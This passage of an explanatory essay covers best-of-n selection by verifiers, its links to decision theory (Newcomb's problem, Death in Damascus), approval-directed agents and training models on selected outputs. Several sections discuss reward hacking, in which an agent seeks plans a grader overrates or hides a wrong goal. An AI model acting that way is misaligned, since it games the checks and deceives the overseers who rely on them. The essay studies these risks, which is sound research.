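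Training on records from several models can reverse this. Suppose half the records come from a model that takes one box 90% of the time, and half from a model that does so 10% of the time. Among all records of taking one box, the opaque box was full in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Among records of taking two, it was full in 18%. A verifier that isn't told which model produced each record learns values of $820,000 for one box and $181,000 for two, so it ranks them as evidential decision theory does. The developer's choice of training data has then determined which of the two theories the system follows, perhaps without the developer noticing.

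In this case, the confounded estimate leads to a better policy, because if the predictor knows the whole system's policy, a system that always takes one box always finds the million. In the bug case, following a confounded estimate made results worse, because a new policy for choosing fixes doesn't change how hard the bugs are.

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a value for each action and come to almost always take the action with the highest value. They prove that if the learned values become accurate and the agent's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, meaning that no other action would have a higher expected reward when the environment is responding to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take two boxes, although always taking one box earns more. Repeatedly retraining a verifier on the system's latest records is a similar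 process, so the verifier may also come to favor two boxes.

Selection can also hurt by making a system predictable. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and dies if Death goes to the same city. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent's policy does. The best policy is to choose each city with 50% probability, which gives a 50% chance of survival. Suppose π₀ does this, but a verifier gives one city a slightly higher score. Best-of-10 then picks that city 99.9% of the time, and the chance of survival falls to 0.2%, whichever city the verifier prefers.

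### Approval-directed agents

If the scores determine the choice, the system might seem to be pursuing the verifier's approval. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building agents that choose actions by how much an overseer would approve of them. Oesterheld's model is based on this idea. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Best-of-n has the same form, with a verifier's score as the estimate and the candidate set as the list of actions.

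One argument for approval-directed agents is that they commit the developer to very little in advance. An agent built around a fixed goal or a bad decision theory might never correct the mistake on its own. An approval-directed agent leaves such questions to the overseer, who can decide them as they arise. According to Oesterheld's result, the overseer must rate actions before seeing their outcomes. Otherwise the agent's own decision theory determines the choice. He notes that early ratings are less accurate and may slow the agent's learning.

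A second argument is that mistakes should do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves halfheartedly, and somebody soon notices. An agent with the wrong goal may have a reason to hide the problem. Arthur also has no reason to influence Hugh's future ratings, because he takes the action he expects Hugh to rate highest, not the one that would make Hugh more generous later. Similarly, the argmax in best-of-n compares scores that already exist, so it favors an action for its effect on the verifier only if the verifier's scores happen to reward that effect.

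The design also limits what the agent can achieve, because an action must look good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, for example, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh considers good, even if Arthur knew better ones. Arbital suggests ways to raise this limit, such as giving Hugh more time, assistants and computing power, or letting one approval-directed agent help oversee the next.

The rating scale also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh should instead give a very low rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a slightly reduced one to unnecessary caution. The 0-or-1 scale has the same problem as a verifier that predicts success and ignores how bad failure would be.

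Arbital's essay acknowledges that Hugh might give some actions high ratings because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximizes his approval might find and take those actions. To address this, the essay proposes that Arthur also choose his internal steps of reasoning by Hugh's approval. Hugh would then disapprove of any step that searches for flaws in his ratings. According to the essay, the most important open question is whether developers can build an intelligent agent of this kind without creating goal-directed behavior inside it.

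### The argument against maximizing a grade

Some alignment researchers think this weakness rules out the whole approach. They compare two ways a mother could get her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or make him care about how highly she would rate his plans. At first, he would study either way. But in the second case, as he got smarter, he would find plans that she overrates. If she had a crush on the gym teacher, for example, she might slightly overrate plans that involved spending time near the teacher. Eventually, the son's highest-rated plan might have nothing to do with school.

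The critics argue that the second boy never wanted to work hard, so the better he understands his mother's ratings, the further he gets from what she wanted. He doesn't need to interfere with her, because he can search for errors in his own mental model of her ratings. An agent that only wants a high grade and can consider any plan will likewise look for the inputs that the grader overrates most. A more accurate grader helps only if the agent can't find any errors in it, and the critics doubt that anyone can build such a grader for an agent of similar intelligence.

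The critics direct this argument at agents whose main or only goal is a high grade. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best isn't such an agent, because they aren't trying to find a plan that fools their own judgment. The critics also expect serious trouble when an action can be several paragraphs of text, as it can for a language model, and less trouble when there are only a few simple actions.

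Defenders of graders reply that giving an agent the right values directly is also difficult. A developer who wants an agent to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for showing a picture of diamonds to its camera, and the agent might learn to value pictures. Catching this mistake during training requires a good grader. Critics answer that an agent with slightly wrong values can still behave well, but one badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that only wants a high grade.

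Defenders also argue that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can't find its errors. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, which would make it harder to fool. And they point out that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because its safety then depends on where those plans came from.

The last reply is the most relevant to best-of-n. If π₀ is an ordinary language model, it doesn't search for high scores, and changing the verifier wouldn't change its outputs. The argmax favors overrated candidates, which is how reward hacking arises, but it can choose only among n samples. The critics' argument applies much more strongly if π₀ has learned to produce whatever the verifier scores highly.

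Participants in the debate compare this to charities reviewing grant proposals. Some applicants try to exploit the reviewers, and charities have to guard against that, but reviewing proposals isn't hopeless. Critics reply that someone designing such a system from scratch shouldn't fill it with applicants who only want a high rating.

### Training the proposer on winners

A developer can turn a filtered proposer into one that aims for high scores by training it on the outputs the verifier selects. The simplest method is to run best-of-n on many tasks and train the model to imitate the selected outputs. Sessa and colleagues' BOND trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution, so that a single sample is as good as the best of n.

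Repeated rounds of training compound the selection. After one round of perfect imitation, the probability that a single output has a score percentile of at most t, measured under the original π₀, is t^n. Best-of-n on the new model raises that probability to the nth power, giving t^(n²). Three rounds with n = 10 therefore have the same effect as best-of-1,000 on the original model, although the program never compares more than ten candidates at a time.

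In the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 candidates was worthless but scored highest, three rounds raise the share of single draws that are worthless to 63%. The density ratio is still at most n in each round, but it is measured relative to the latest model. A safety test of the original π₀ therefore provides little information about the system after three rounds.

Training on winners can also change which decision theory the model appears to follow. Suppose a model takes one box half the time in Newcomb's problem, and a predictor forecasts each run's action with 90% accuracy. The developer completes n runs, keeps the run with the highest payoff, and trains the model to imitate it. A run earns the highest possible payoff, $1,001,000, when it takes two boxes after a wrong forecast. Only 5% of runs do this, but a batch of 64 includes at least one 96% of the time.

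With n = 64, the model learns to take two boxes 96% of the time after one round and almost always after two. Its average payoff falls from about $500,000 to about $101,000, because the predictor now usually forecasts two boxes. With n = 4, the model so rarely takes two boxes after a forecast of one that it takes one box in 75% of the winning runs, and after further rounds it almost always takes one. If a verifier had scored the actions by their average payoffs, before the forecast was known, most of the winning actions would have been to take one box for any n above 1.

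The same problem arises without a predictor. Selecting runs by their results favors risky actions that happened to succeed, and a model that imitates those runs learns to take the same risks, even though they may fail the next time.

### Training the proposer for selection

A developer can also train a model to produce candidates suited to best-of-n. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) maximize the average true reward of the selected output instead of the average reward of a single draw. These goals can require different behavior. Suppose exactly one of two approaches works on each problem, and the first works on 70% of problems, but the model can't tell which ones. With one attempt, the model should always use the first approach. With ten attempts and a perfect verifier, choosing either approach with equal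 probability each time succeeds on 99.9% of problems, even though each attempt has only a 50% chance of success.

When answers are either right or wrong and the verifier is perfect, the training objective is pass@n. For one problem, this equals 1 − f^n, where f is the probability that a single attempt fails. A small increase in the chance that one attempt succeeds raises the objective by n·f^(n−1) times as much. For n = 32, this multiplier is about 12 if 97% of attempts fail and almost zero if half of them fail. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and does little to improve the model on problems that 32 attempts already solve.

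The argmax has no useful derivative, so for other rewards the researchers replace the best-of-n distribution with an approximation whose density ratio is proportional to e^(λt), where t is the score percentile and λ depends on n. This approximation has the same form as the rule with the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and it lets them train the model with ordinary gradient methods.

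Chow and colleagues report that training Gemma 2B, a small model, raised its best-of-32 accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples rose by more percentage points, from 60.0% to 67.0%, but the verifier still chose a wrong answer on more than half of those problems. The trained models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones.

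The effect on reward hacking depends on what the developer rewards. If the reward is the verifier's score, the model learns to produce candidates that the verifier overrates, as the critics of approval-directed agents predict. In one of Chow and colleagues' methods, a verifier picks the winner, but the model's reward depends on whether the winner is actually good. If an overrated candidate wins and then fails, training makes similar candidates less likely. When a winner does well, training also lowers the probability of candidates that the verifier would have scored higher. The model can therefore learn to compensate for the verifier's errors if the developer can reliably measure true reward during training.

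### When the rule is no longer only in the code

A developer can usually change best-of-n by editing a few lines of the program. Reducing n weakens the selection, replacing the verifier changes the scores, and logging the candidates shows what the program rejected. These changes have much less effect once a model has learned to imitate the selected outputs. Even with n set to 1, the model still behaves as though it had selected from many candidates. A new verifier can choose only among the model's outputs, so it can't recover options that the model has learned not to propose.

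The original verifier's errors remain too. If that verifier was trained on the engineers' records, it favored quick patches, and a model trained to imitate its choices may propose almost nothing else. A corrected verifier would then need many more samples to find a careful rewrite, or the developer would have to retrain the model.

Training the proposer on the winners of best-of-n, the outputs the verifier scores highest, makes it harder to tell which decision theory the system follows. Without that training, a developer can give the verifier both options in Newcomb's problem and compare the scores. A model trained on winners has no separate scores to inspect, so the developer has to test how it behaves, including in situations unlike those in its training. Oesterheld leaves open which decision theories, if any, describe how current reinforcement learning methods maximize reward. Bell and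 colleagues answer part of this question for agents that learn a value for each action, but their theorem doesn't cover a language model that imitates the winners of best-of-n.
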